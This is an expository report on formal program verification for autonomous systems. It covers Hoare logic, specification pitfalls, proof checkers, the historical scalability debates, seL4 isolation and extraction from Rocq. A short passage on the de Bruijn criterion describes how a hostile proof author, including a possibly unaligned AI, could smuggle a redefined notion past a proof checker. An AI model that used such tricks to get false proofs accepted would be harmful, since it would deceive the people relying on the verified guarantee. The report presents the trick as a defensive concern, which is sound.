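# Program verification for autonomous systems, and whether it can be built at scale

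## What it means to prove a program correct

Program verification means proving that a program meets its specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. In formal verification, a machine checks every step of the proof, which covers every case that a mathematical model of the program allows. Researchers have verified compilers and operating systems this way. Some propose it as the way to make drones, road vehicles, robots and AI agents trustworthy, while sceptics have long argued that such proofs cannot scale to software of realistic size. Judging between them requires some understanding of what a proof about a program does and does not establish.

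### Testing and proof

Most programmers gain confidence in a program by running it. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), the computer scientist Tony Hoare described how programmers usually try particular cases, change the program when the results are wrong, and after enough successes come to believe that it will always work. This often took more than half of a project's time, by his estimate, and the resulting belief still rested on a sample of the possible inputs. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion per second would need nearly six centuries to try them all.

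Dijkstra made the best-known remark on the subject in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he wrote that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Taken literally, this is too strong because, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, testing every input of a function with finitely many inputs proves it correct. A function of a single 8-bit number can be checked this way because it has only 256 inputs. Software that reads several sensors many times a second, and whose behaviour depends on what it read before, has too many possible sequences of inputs to test them all.

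A program proof can cover all possible inputs without testing each one, just as algebra shows that (a + b)² equals a² + 2ab + b² without checking every pair of numbers. It uses variables and a model of what each instruction does to the computer's memory, and never runs the program. The proof therefore depends heavily on the model. *Introduction to C program proof with Frama-C and its WP plugin* (Blanchard, 2020) gives a rule for building one. The model may include behaviour that the real program never shows, but it must not omit behaviour that the program does show, because a bug could be in the omitted part. If the model includes too much extra behaviour, some of it may be faulty, and the proof of a correct program will then fail.

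### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

Hoare's paper supplied the notation that the field still uses, in a slightly altered form. A Hoare triple is written

{P} C {Q}

where C is a piece of program, P is the precondition (what must be true before C runs) and Q is the postcondition (what must be true afterwards). The triple means that if P holds when C starts, and C finishes, then Q holds at the end. A small instance is

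{x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1}

in which the instruction adds one to x. Hoare's rule for assignments works backwards. Take the postcondition, put the new value x + 1 wherever x stands, and the result is what must have been true beforehand: x + 1 ≥ 1, which is the same as x ≥ 0. That is the precondition, so the triple holds.

The triple holds for mathematical integers, but on some machines adding one to the largest representable integer gives zero, so the triple is false for that one value of x. A proof for such a machine needs a stronger precondition that excludes the largest integer. Hoare discussed this and two other treatments of overflow, and observed that properties deduced from one may not hold on a machine that follows another.

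Loops need one more idea, because the number of times a loop will run is usually unknown in advance. An invariant is a statement that is true before the loop starts and that each pass through the loop preserves. It is therefore still true when the loop ends, however many passes there were. Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r:

```
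r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r - y;  q := q + 1
```

The invariant is x = r + y × q. At the start r is x and q is zero, so it holds. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds y to y × q, so the sum doesn't change. With x = 17 and y = 5, the pair (r, q) goes from (17, 0) to (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and r + 5q is 17 every time. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, so at the end x = r + y × q and r < y, which is what division with remainder means.

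Because of the words "and C finishes", the triple applies only to runs that end. It therefore remains true when y is zero, even though the loop then subtracts zero for ever. Hoare acknowledged that his rules gave no basis for proving termination. Proofs using his rules establish only partial correctness. Total correctness also requires an argument that the program stops, usually based on a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall for ever. In the division program, r is such a quantity if y is greater than zero. Alan Turing had already used this idea in 1949, according to *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the engineering of verified software.

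### The larger of two integers

Suppose that a programmer needs a function that takes two integers, a and b, and returns the larger. The obvious code returns a if a > b and otherwise returns b. A natural first specification has no precondition and this postcondition:

result ≥ a and result ≥ b

The proof has two cases. If a > b, the result is a, which is at least a and at least b. Otherwise, the result is b, which is at least b and, since a is not greater than b, also at least a. Blanchard ran this example through Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, and the tool proved it easily.

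He then replaced the body of the function with a single instruction that returns the largest integer the machine can represent, whatever a and b are. The new program is useless, and it meets the specification perfectly: the largest integer is at least a and at least b. Nothing is wrong with the proof. The statement was too weak, and the remedy is a second clause:

result = a or result = b

The sensible program satisfies both clauses. The constant program now fails on almost every input, for instance on 42 and 37.

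Blanchard found the weakness by a method that resembles testing. He wrote a few lines of code that called the function on 42 and 37, then tried to prove with the tool that the answer was 42. The proof failed because the tool uses only the function's specification to analyze a call, and the first specification implied only that the answer was at least 42.

Even the repaired version is only partial. Prevosto's *ACSL Mini-Tutorial*, an introduction to Frama-C's specification language, starts from the same two clauses and acknowledges that they don't prevent the function from changing an unrelated variable, so a careful author also lists what the function may modify. Prevosto gives another example, a function that should put two stored numbers in order, with the postcondition that the first is no greater than the second. A program that overwrites both numbers with zero satisfies this postcondition.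 He expects partial specifications to be the usual case in real projects and offers no general test of how complete one has to be.

A specification can also go wrong by being impossible to satisfy. If a precondition requires a to be both less than and greater than zero, Frama-C will accept a proof of anything, because no input meets the condition. The tool has an option that looks for such contradictions, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

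Blanchard sorts programming errors into code that breaks the rules of its language, code that departs from its specification, and specifications that do not express what their writers wanted. Proof can rule out the first two but not the third. This limit matters in practice for machines that move. For example, a vehicle controller that never drives would meet a specification that said only "never drive into anything".

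### Three families of method

Model checking is the most automated method. The user describes the system as a set of states with transitions between them and marks some states as errors, and a program explores which states the system can reach. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (Kerber, Lange and Rowat, 2018) places model checking among the decidable methods, which have a procedure that always ends with a yes or a no. Decidability makes push-button tools possible. Large systems are still hard to check, because each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states, and forty such variables already allow about a trillion. Good solvers are fast on typical problems, but in the worst case they must try every combination. Users therefore simplify the model, which loses detail. Blanchard's example is a stopwatch reduced to three states: stopped, paused and running. A model checker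 can handle this model immediately, but the model has no time variable, so it cannot be used to check whether a bug lets the time keep counting when the watch is not running.

In automated deductive verification, the programmer annotates the program text with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. A tool such as Frama-C or Dafny works backwards through the instructions, as in the assignment example above, and produces a list of logical formulas that, if all true, make the program correct. It passes these to a solver, a program that automatically searches for a proof or a counterexample in logic and arithmetic (Z3 and Alt-Ergo are widely used). The function for the larger of two integers can be verified with only its specification. For harder programs, someone has to find the loop invariants, and solvers often fail on properties that require a careful argument by induction. When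 a solver fails, the formula may be false, or the solver may not have found the proof.

In interactive proof, a person or an AI system constructs the argument inside a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs that a machine can check. The main ones are Rocq (called Coq until recently and in most of the literature), Isabelle/HOL and Lean. The author gives commands called tactics, each of which either settles the current goal or breaks it into smaller ones. A typical tactic is "prove this by induction on the length of the list". The logics behind these systems can express nearly all of mathematics, and therefore nearly any property of a program that someone can state exactly. Because the logics are so expressive, no procedure can decide every question stated in them. The author must supply whatever the automation does not find, and this labour is the main limit on what can be proved.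 Interactive proof can also be combined with automated solvers. Frama-C users, for example, can send a formula that the solvers failed to prove to Rocq and prove it by hand.

### Why an untrusted author can supply a proof

Most readers could not verify a large proof by eye, and its author may be careless or dishonest. Proof assistants deal with this by separating the search for a proof from the checking of it. The search may involve thousands of lines of possibly faulty tactics, but it produces a chain of elementary logical steps. A small program, the proof checker, examines each step and accepts or rejects the whole proof. Ringer and colleagues confine their survey to systems built on this principle, which is called the de Bruijn criterion after the mathematician whose Automath system pioneered it. They cite one group that tried to find how small a checker for a practical application could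 be, and got it below 2,700 lines.

A buggy tactic in such a system can waste time, but it cannot make the system accept a false theorem. For the same reason, it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) list a human, a tactic and an AI as interchangeable sources of a proof, and compare the proof to a cryptographic certificate, which may be hard to produce but is easy to check.

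Two things can still go wrong. The checker may contain an error; as the course text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* warns, the design is not automatically sound. Or the checker may correctly verify a different theorem from the one the reader had in mind. The guide *Adversarial inputs* describes how a hostile author could redefine a notion deep in the supporting files, where no referee will look. If "x ≥ y" secretly meant "x is an integer, like y", every function that returns an integer would provably return a result ≥ a and ≥ b. For high-stakes cases, including "unaligned AI", the Lean reference manual prescribes that the person who wants the proof write the theorem in a trusted environment. A separate tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation, confirms that it proves that theorem, and replays it through Lean's own checker, an external one, or both.

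Even when the checker accepts a proof, a user has to trust everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. This is called the trusted computing base. Ringer and colleagues, following an earlier analysis by Ramana Kumar, divide it into the formal models of components, such as a model of the processor; components that nobody has modelled, often the linker or the operating system; and the tools that check the proofs. For the function above, verified with Frama-C, the base includes Frama-C's model of how C behaves, the solver, the compiler that turns the C into machine code, and the processor. A proof assistant replaces the solver with a small checker, but users must still trust the compiler unless someone has verified it too. Hoare foresaw an ideal in which the program, compiler and hardware design are all proved correct and confidence is "limited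 only by the reliability of the electronics".

The word "kernel" has two unrelated meanings in writing on program verification. Ringer and colleagues, like most writers on proof assistants, use it for the proof checker. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* uses it for the core of an operating system, the part that controls memory, processor time and communication between programs. seL4 is a small kernel of this kind, with a machine-checked proof of its C code. In this report, "kernel" always means the operating-system kind.

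### The layers of an autonomous system

An autonomous system senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, without a person approving each step. Examples include a delivery drone and an AI agent that reads files and runs commands on a computer. The software of such a system falls roughly into four layers. The perception layer turns raw input, such as camera images, into an estimate of the situation. The decision layer chooses what to do next, such as going around a tree, landing or turning back. The control layer converts that choice into commands to motors or other equipment and continually corrects them. Underneath, the operating system divides the processor and memory among the other programs and keeps them from interfering with one another.

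The layers differ in how easy they are to specify. The rule that one program must not alter another's memory is a statement about memory addresses, which is easy to express in logic. A controller's specification can be equally exact about numbers, but a claim about where the drone will be also needs a model of wind, mass and motors, and that model becomes part of the trusted computing base. A decision layer may follow explicit rules, or it may be a trained neural network with no written rules. For perception, it is hard to see what the postcondition would be. "Report a pedestrian if and only if there is one" is clear in English, but it relates an array of pixels to a street, and no one can state that relation as precisely as "result = a or result = b".

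A proof about one layer also depends on assumptions about the neighbouring layers. A verified controller that receives a wrong position will steer to the wrong place, even though it meets its specification. Assessing whether verification can make autonomous systems trustworthy therefore means asking, for each layer, whether it can be proved correct, how much work the proof takes, and how much assurance the proof gives once the trusted computing base is taken into account.

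## Arguments that program proofs cannot scale, and the replies

Critics made most of the arguments against verifying large programs when researchers had verified only fairly small ones. The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made several in a 1979 paper, and the philosopher James Fetzer added another in 1988. Some of the arguments, if sound, would mean that no real program can be proved correct. According to the others, proof is possible but costs too much or establishes too little.

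### Proofs that nobody reads

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) begins with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician with a new proof explains it to colleagues, circulates a draft and submits it to a journal. Readers who find it interesting restate it, generalise it and use it in their own proofs, and after enough of this they regard the theorem as established. Until then, the written proof counts for little. Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture (that four colours are enough for any map) stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. In a more recent case, two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same object and exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's.

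De Millo and colleagues argued that program proofs cannot earn belief the way theorems do, because they are "long and involved but shallow". They imagined a 300-line input/output package with a 20,000-line verification that nobody would explain to a friend or borrow an idea from. They made no exception for air-traffic control or missile systems. They wrote that an unread proof was worthless, and that nobody could force himself to read such a proof, however high the stakes.

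The critics were right that nobody would read the proofs. Klein (2010), in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, describes the proof of seL4's C code, which he and his colleagues finished in 2009. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, more than any member of the team could keep in mind and far too many to check by hand. The team could trust it because a small proof checker in Isabelle/HOL checked every step, however tedious.

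The computer scientist W. D. Maurer had given this reply in one of the letters that the same journal printed as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). He observed that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces, and that programmers had once objected to compilers on much the same grounds. He also thought the examples of faulty mathematics supported the opposite conclusion, since those errors had survived for lack of checking by computer. Another correspondent, Harvey Abramson, asked who would verify the verifier. The practical answer is to make the checker small enough for people to examine, as the designers of proof assistants have done.

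Even when a machine checks the proof, somebody still has to read the theorem. Klein says that a body certifying a verified system must scrutinise the specification, the properties claimed for it, and the underlying model of the C language. The model of C stays the same from one program to the next, so confidence in it can build up over many projects. Something like the social process that De Millo and colleagues described does operate here. Ringer and colleagues list several projects that reuse the formal model of C from CompCert, a verified compiler, and the people working on those projects have good reason to notice errors in the model.

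In their response to the letters, De Millo and colleagues demanded objective evidence that proof works at least as well as ordinary testing, and complained that they had only verifiers' testimonials. The demand was fair, but no argument about the nature of proof can meet it. Leslie Lamport, who wrote another of the letters, later said in a note on his *Letter to the Editor* that De Millo and colleagues' paper contained excellent observations but presented a false choice between engineers who ignored verification completely and an unrealistic view of verification that only naive enthusiasts held. He admitted that there were quite a few of these enthusiasts.

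### Abstract programs and physical machines

Fetzer's objection would apply even to a perfect proof that everyone had read. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures and can be reasoned about deductively, from programs, which are causal models of those structures. He argued that a running program is a state of a physical machine, and that no deduction can guarantee what a physical machine will do. He therefore concluded that a completely reliable and generally applicable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

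Ten researchers protested in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee. They pointed to technical papers that carefully stated the limits of proof, and observed that Fetzer's reasoning would count equally against any research that analyses programs without running them. Fetzer replied that he had found the promise in the writings of Hoare and Dijkstra. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is not conclusive. He denied having called verification useless. His thesis was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

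That version of the thesis is hard to dispute. Even Hoare's ideal of a fully verified system depended on its electronics. The stronger claim, that verifying a real program is impossible, is false if taken literally. Ladkin refutes it in a few lines in *Fetzer* (2019), a message to a mailing list on system safety. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, including one that is running on a machine. This refutation works only because the specification requires nothing of the machine, and a program can meet a specification that does only if the compiler and the hardware behave as the proof assumes.

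In practice, the reply is to list the assumptions a proof depends on. Klein's list for the 2009 proof of seL4 consisted of the C compiler and linker, the hand-written assembly code, the hardware, the instructions that manage the processor's caches and address translation, and the code that starts the system. Engineers can test each of these, and can sometimes prove one correct and remove it from the list. Klein mentions two projects that extended proofs about system software down to verified hardware, one of them in the 1980s.

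Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares program verification with physics. Newton derived theorems about a mathematical model of the world. The model fails for electrons and black holes, yet it is accurate enough to land people on the Moon. A programmer's model of a computer likewise leaves out overheating and melted components, and someone has to deal with those by other means. Paulson asked Klein what his colleagues still test on seL4. They test the code that the proof assumes to be correct and kernel configurations that the proof does not cover. They also test whether the interface is the one they intended, how fast the kernel runs, and how it works with various libraries.

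Paulson concludes that Fetzer's argument applies only to someone who would give up testing altogether. Fetzer (1990) was already close to this position. He wrote that people can accept running a system assessed only formally when mistakes matter little, as in a video game, but not in radiation therapy. Testing alone would not be enough for radiation therapy either. An experienced driver can judge from a short drive how a car will behave on a steep hill, but Paulson compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully and might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

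Fetzer gave the example of cruise missiles that reprogram themselves on the way to the target, and suggested that his critics ride along to verify each new program. In some cases the new programs would not need to be verified one by one, because a proof about the program that generates them can cover them all, as the proof of a verified compiler covers every program it translates. This requires a generator simple enough to verify and an exact statement of what its output must do.

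De Millo and colleagues raised a related worry about how engineers behave. The designers of Euclid, a language intended for verified programs, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected verified programs to have none. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect, meaning that a system fails worse the more firmly its designers believe it cannot fail. The warning is sound, because a proof that assumes the memory chips work gives no reason to remove the code that handles a broken one.

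### No procedure for every program

Another objection comes from a result in logic, Rice's theorem. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

Suppose a procedure D could tell, for any program, whether it returns zero on every input. Given any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x, and returns zero if P finishes. Q returns zero on every input exactly when P halts on x. Applying D to Q would reveal whether P halts on x, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every P and x. A similar construction works for the other properties the theorem covers.

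Strictly, the theorem is about idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a procedure exists in principle, but it may need more resources than any computer could have. De Millo and colleagues cited Albert Meyer's calculation that a computer able to decide the truth of every formula of up to a thousand bits in a certain simple set would have to fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of protons.

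Maurer answered that this reasoning goes from "we cannot prove every correct program correct" to "we cannot prove any correct program correct". The same step would lead from Turing's theorem to the false conclusion that nobody can ever show that a particular program halts. He gave the example of a colleague who had a short program for sorting 100 numbers and could not see how to prove that it halts. The program compares the number at position I with the next one. If they are in order, I goes up by one. If they are out of order, the program swaps them and I goes down by one, except at the start of the list, where it goes up. The program ends when I reaches 100, but because I can go down as well as up, it is not obvious that this ever happens.

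Maurer thought of the answer while driving home and turned back to tell his colleague. Let U be the number of pairs anywhere in the list, adjacent or not, that are out of order, and consider the quantity 2U − I + 99:

| What the loop does | Change in U | Change in I | Change in 2U − I + 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Swap at position 1 | −1 | +1 | −3 |
| Swap anywhere else | −1 | −1 | −1 |

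The quantity falls on every pass. It is never negative at the start of a pass, because U is at least zero and I is then at most 99, so the loop must end. A list of 100 numbers has 4,950 pairs, so the quantity starts at 9,998 at most and the loop runs fewer than ten thousand times. This proof uses an idea about this one program and does not require a general procedure for deciding whether programs halt.

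De Millo and colleagues replied that Maurer had enjoyed this problem because the program was compact and clean. They doubted that he would spend a drive home thinking about a report writer inside someone's accounting package. Their objection is about labour, so undecidability is not relevant to it.

Engineers avoid the theoretical limit by choosing which programs to write. If nobody can prove that a loop ends, the programmer can replace it with one that counts down from a fixed number. De Millo and colleagues noticed that verifiers were already doing this, concentrating on "verifiable" programs and on languages that encourage people to write them. They considered this a retreat because it would exclude many valuable programs. Rice's theorem does not support that last claim. Whether useful programs can be written in a provable form is an empirical question, and the answer differs between the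 layers of an autonomous system. Running a trained neural network of fixed size once is a finite calculation, so undecidability is not the relevant obstacle there, and the lack of a specification is a much bigger problem.

### Moving the error into the specification

De Millo and colleagues argued that because people's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, getting from one to the other must involve an informal step that no proof can cover. Maurer agreed that nobody can prove that a specification is what the users wanted, and said that in practice specifications usually contain more of the bugs. A verified program might well send out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had specified that it shouldn't. He compared this to workers who slow a business down by obeying every rule to the letter.

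Joshua Turner took the argument further in another of the 1979 letters. He wrote that a machine-readable specification is itself a program, about as long as the program being verified and just as prone to mistakes, so a proof would show only that two encodings of the same wishes agree. De Millo and colleagues added in their response that if specifications really were less error-prone than programs, nobody would need to write the program. Jones (2019), in *Fetzer*, a reply in the same mailing-list discussion as Ladkin's message, describes verification as N-version programming with N equal to two. In N-version programming, people write several programs for one task and compare them. Jones argues that the correctness comes from a sleight of hand, because one of the two programs is "deemed to be correct" simply by being named the specification.

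For many programs, though, the specification is far shorter than the code and could not take its place. A sorting routine must return its input rearranged into order, with nothing added or lost. That sentence specifies the result of any sorting routine, even a fast one with hundreds of lines, but contains no instructions for sorting. By contrast, the payroll of the French national railway, an example from De Millo and colleagues, used more than 3,000 pay rates, and any specification of it would have to list them all. If someone copied a rate wrongly into the specification, a program proved to meet it would pay the wrong wage. The strength of Turner's argument therefore depends on how much shorter and clearer the specification is than the code.

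Even when a specification is about as long as its program, a proof that they agree on every input exposes any mistake that is in only one of them. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that this check has value only if people derive the specification and the program independently, and in real projects they revise each in light of the other. A team that responds to every failed proof by editing the specification will end up with one that treats the program's bugs as correct behavior.

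A partial remedy is to prove things about the specification as well. seL4's C code can do only what its specification allows. Klein explains that researchers can therefore prove a property of the specification and conclude that the code has it too, provided that this relation preserves that kind of property. The property can be a short statement that someone wrote independently, such as a rule about which program may access which memory. If the specification contradicts the rule, the proof will fail. Some useful properties don't need to be specified for each system. For example, the seL4 proof implies that the kernel has no buffer overflows (writes beyond the end of a block of memory). Klein points out that it does not imply "security" in general, because nobody has said what that means.

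In a 1979 letter, Richard Hill, who had written statistical software for ten years, argued that methods for avoiding wrong specifications were much more urgent than methods for proving that programs meet them. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent on average 48 percent of their staff hours maintaining and enhancing existing programs. Of that time, 40 percent went on enhancements that users had asked for, and only 17 percent on emergency fixes and routine debugging. The survey is good evidence about business software in the 1970s, whose users could report a fault and wait for the next version, but much weaker evidence about a flight controller, where a single coding error can destroy the aircraft before anyone can report it.

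The specification objection describes a real limit on what any proof can establish. This limit matters more for some parts of a system than for others. It also matters more now that AI systems can write many of the proofs, because writing the specification becomes the main task left to people.

### Whether proof effort outgrows the code

De Millo and colleagues considered one defence of verification attractive, and called it the scaling-up argument. It holds that researchers who now verify small algorithms will later verify harder ones, and that because large systems consist of algorithms, the proof of a large system will be the sum of many small proofs. They accepted that proofs of algorithms would improve but rejected the rest, comparing it to the idea that babysitting a sleeping child for an hour scales up to raising a family of ten. They cited an estimate that more than half of the code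 in a production system consists of user interfaces and error messages.

They also argued that programs lack continuity. Changing one line, or even one bit, can wreck a program in ways nobody predicted, so they saw no reason why a proof of one version should help with the next. They said no researcher would spend two or three years verifying software that was going to change.

Maurer replied that the parts of a well-made program have their own specifications. A program with a main routine and n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, because the proof of each routine uses only the specifications of the routines it calls. A change inside one subroutine leaves the other proofs intact as long as its specification stays the same. Flipping a random bit in a correct program usually makes it incorrect, and no proof of an incorrect program should succeed. The relevant changes are careful ones from one correct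 program to another, and for these Maurer expected the proof to change somewhat more than the code, but not much more.

Whether program proofs can scale depends on the structure of the code. Suppose a program has k operations on shared data, and each must preserve m facts about that data. The proof must then cover k × m cases. Doubling both the operations and the facts quadruples the number of cases, so the proof grows faster than the code. If the same operations were divided among components that access each other's data only through short specifications, the work would grow roughly in line with the number of components. Operating-system kernels tend to be hard to divide this way. Klein writes that microkernels such as seL4 usually lack modularity and strong internal abstractions, and he expected application code to be easier to verify at scale.

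The worry about change has partly come true. Ringer and colleagues report that seemingly unrelated changes can break existing proofs in a large project, and they describe tools that find the broken proofs quickly or help repair them. Proofs of changing software therefore need continual upkeep, which takes work but is possible.

The prediction that real programs could never be verified was wrong. De Millo and colleagues wrote that nobody had verified a single working system, and that a verifier would never answer "verified" for a real program. *Program Verification*, an early overview of the field, reported that researchers had by then verified a compiler of about 3,000 lines and a communications interface for a computer network of more than 4,200. The seL4 proof covered about 10,000 lines of C. The claim that verification is too expensive has held up much better. In 1979, Maurer offered to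 prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000, admitted that this was not worth the money, and described verification as having gone from impossible to "merely hideously expensive". Thirty years later, Klein, like Maurer, assumed that people would write the proofs. He judged the method behind the seL4 proof too costly for casual software development. He thought it might reach some hundreds of thousands of lines of well-structured code within a few years, but saw no prospect of proving full correctness for systems of millions of lines.

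### A small proof inside a large system

De Millo and colleagues denied that anyone could verify a system "large enough and flexible enough to do any real-world task". Klein accepts that the whole system may be far too large to verify, but proposes working out how much of it has to be correct for one particular property to hold, and leaving the rest, which is most of the system, unproved.

The seL4 kernel lets a program act on a piece of memory, a communication channel or a device only if the program presents a capability, which is a reference to the object together with a set of access rights. The designer divides the system into components and gives each one only the capabilities it needs. The analysis then assumes that the large components may attempt any operation at any moment. If the required property still holds, nobody has to read or prove the code in those components. A few components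 may hold capabilities that could break the property if misused. The designer keeps these trusted components small and proves them correct.

Klein's example is a device that connects one terminal to either of two computer networks, A and B, which hold secrets at different levels. The networks may be hostile and may collude, but information must not pass through the device from one to the other. The device runs two ordinary Linux systems, one to take the user's requests and one to route data to the selected network. Each has roughly a million lines of code, and the analysis treats both as untrusted. When the user switches networks, a component called the Router Manager destroys the routing Linux, clears the network cards, and starts a fresh copy with access only to the other network. The Router Manager has about 2,000 lines and is the only trusted component outside the kernel once the system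 is running. A proof that the device keeps the networks apart therefore has to cover about 12,000 lines, including the kernel, but not the million or more lines of untrusted code.

Klein and his colleagues gave every component in a formal model of the design one extra bit, which is set as soon as the component could have had access to data from network A. They then proved in Isabelle/HOL that no sequence of operations ever sets the bit for the card connected to network B, which took three to four weeks. They also confirmed this with the model checker SPIN in less than a week's work, but had to simplify the model further to do so.

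This was a proof about a design, and Klein acknowledged the gaps. The model described the Router Manager in a toy language, and nobody had yet proved that its C code behaved the same way. The device ran on a version of seL4 for a processor that the proof did not cover. The team also still had to prove that the start-up code hands out the right capabilities and that the kernel has no other channels through which data could leak. Klein expected all this to be possible with existing methods, but in 2010 his case for verifying systems of a million lines was still a well-founded plan.

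Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark applied the idea to AI in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). They cited seL4 as evidence of progress and proposed building AI systems on similarly verified foundations. They also hoped to verify the designs of AI systems made of separate modules, by combining guarantees about each module into a guarantee about the whole. This second proposal is much more demanding than Klein's, which requires no guarantee about the large components. They noted that ordinary software is correct relative to a known model of a machine, whereas a robot acts in surroundings that its designers only partly know. They suggested that it may be practical to prove that a system acts correctly given the information it has, and acknowledged that learning makes verification harder still. Their paper proposed a research programme and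 contained no verified system.

Klein's argument depends on the premise that the architecture and a few small components can enforce the critical property, whatever the rest of the system does. The premise holds for his device because the property is about access control. For the same reason, it holds for a drone whose camera software must never overwrite the flight controller's memory, and for an AI agent that must never open a network connection.

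Isolation cannot guarantee a property that depends on a judgement only a large component can make. If only the camera software can locate pedestrians, no arrangement of capabilities can ensure that the drone avoids them. Isolation stops a fault in that software from spreading to the flight controller's memory, but the software can still send a wrong position through a permitted channel. The same problem arises with an agent permitted to send email, because the kernel cannot distinguish harmful messages from useful ones. Designers can sometimes substitute a cruder property that a small component can enforce, such as keeping the drone inside a fenced area. That component still needs to know where the drone is, so the position sensor becomes part of the trusted computing base.

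## How a verified algorithm becomes running code on a trusted kernel

A small trusted component usually starts as an algorithm. In the design that advocates of verification commonly propose, an engineer writes the algorithm as a function in a proof assistant and proves its properties there. A tool then translates the function into an ordinary programming language, a step known as extraction, and a compiler turns the translation into machine code. Hand-written code connects the program to sensors and motors, and the program runs as one component among several on a kernel such as seL4. Researchers have implemented all of these steps. A theorem about the algorithm holds for the machine only if every step preserves it, so engineers must either prove each step correct or trust it.

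### A controller written in Rocq

Suppose that a vehicle has to hold a heading. Its sensor measures the error, which is how far the vehicle must still turn, and the controller multiplies the error by a fixed positive number, the gain, to get a command for the steering motor. The motor accepts only commands between −M and M. The controller therefore clamps the product, replacing anything above M with M and anything below −M with −M. In Rocq, the program takes two lines:

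```
Definition clamp (M x : Z) : Z := Z.max (- M) (Z.min M x).
Definition control (M gain error : Z) : Z := clamp M (gain * error).
```

Z is Rocq's type of integers, which has no largest or smallest member. The function is pure, meaning its result depends only on its inputs and computing it changes nothing else, so a proof can treat it like a function in algebra. If M and the gain are positive, we can prove that the command always lies between −M and M (the range theorem) and that it always has the same sign as the error (the sign theorem), which makes the motor turn the vehicle towards its target. The range theorem follows from the definition of clamp alone. The sign theorem also depends on the multiplication, because a positive gain times a positive error is positive, and clamping a positive number to a positive limit leaves it positive.

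A pure function cannot read a sensor or drive a motor. Bergeron and Gorna (2026), in *From Rocq to Metal*, deal with this by writing a whole application as one function:

```
step : State × Event → State × list Effect
```

An event is something that has happened, such as a new sensor reading, and an effect is a description of something to do, such as sending a motor command. Hand-written code waits for an event, passes it to step, carries out the effects and repeats. Proofs about step can therefore cover everything the application decides, including its behaviour over time. Bergeron works for Ledger, which makes devices that sign cryptocurrency transactions. One property of interest is that the device never signs anything the user has not approved. An engineer can prove this by induction on the list of events so far.

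These proofs do not cover the hand-written loop. If the loop reads the sensor's bytes in the wrong order or drives the motor in the wrong direction, the vehicle turns away from its target even though both theorems about the controller remain true.

### What extraction removes

In Rocq, programs and proofs are written in the same language, so a function can take a proof as an argument or return one with its result. A division function can require a proof that the divisor is not zero, and a variant of the controller could return each command with a proof that it is in range. These proofs aren't needed to run the program. Rocq keeps statements to be proved in a separate category, called Prop, and with narrow exceptions it forbids a program to compute different results from different proofs of the same statement. The extractor can therefore erase everything in Prop without changing any result.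 The command and its proof become just a number, and the division function takes only two numbers.

Erasure also removes a safeguard. In Rocq, calling the division function requires a proof that the divisor is not zero. After extraction, hand-written code can call it with zero, and the target language's compiler will not reject the call. The precondition is still necessary, but people now have to ensure it by reading and testing the calling code.

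The extractor could itself have bugs, and users of Rocq's standard one have to trust that it doesn't. They also have to trust their own instructions to it, because they can tell it to replace a Rocq type or function with one from the target language. Bergeron and Gorna use these replacements for operations like hashing, which would be impractical to write in Rocq. They declare the operation in Rocq as an axiom, state any property of it that a proof needs as a further axiom, and link the operation by hand to a Rust function. If the Rust function lacks that property, proofs that rely on it do not apply to the device.

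### A product that wraps around

Replacing numbers is especially tempting because Rocq represents an integer as a chain of binary digits, which is exact but slow. An engineer may tell the extractor to use the machine's integers instead. On a 32-bit build of OCaml, the usual target language, these have 31 bits, because OCaml reserves one bit to distinguish numbers from memory addresses. They run from −2³⁰ to 2³⁰ − 1 (1,073,741,823), and results outside that range wrap around.

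With a gain of 1,000 and an error of 1,100,000, the product should be 1,100,000,000. That is above the limit, so the machine computes

1,100,000,000 − 2³¹ = −1,047,483,648

and clamp turns this into −M (for any M smaller than that number). The correct command was +M. The motor now turns the vehicle at full power in the wrong direction, which increases the error.

The range theorem still holds for the running program, because clamp forces any number into range, including a wrong one. A test that checked only the range would also pass. The sign theorem does not hold for the running program. Its proof is correct, but it is about multiplication in Z, and the processor performs a different operation.

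Given the same inputs, the controller in Bergeron and Gorna's system would issue no command, because the system uses 24-bit integers and its interpreter stops with an error on overflow. The number 1,100,000 fits into 24 bits, but the product does not. A missing command is easier to detect than a wrong one, but hand-written code must then determine what a moving vehicle does without its controller.

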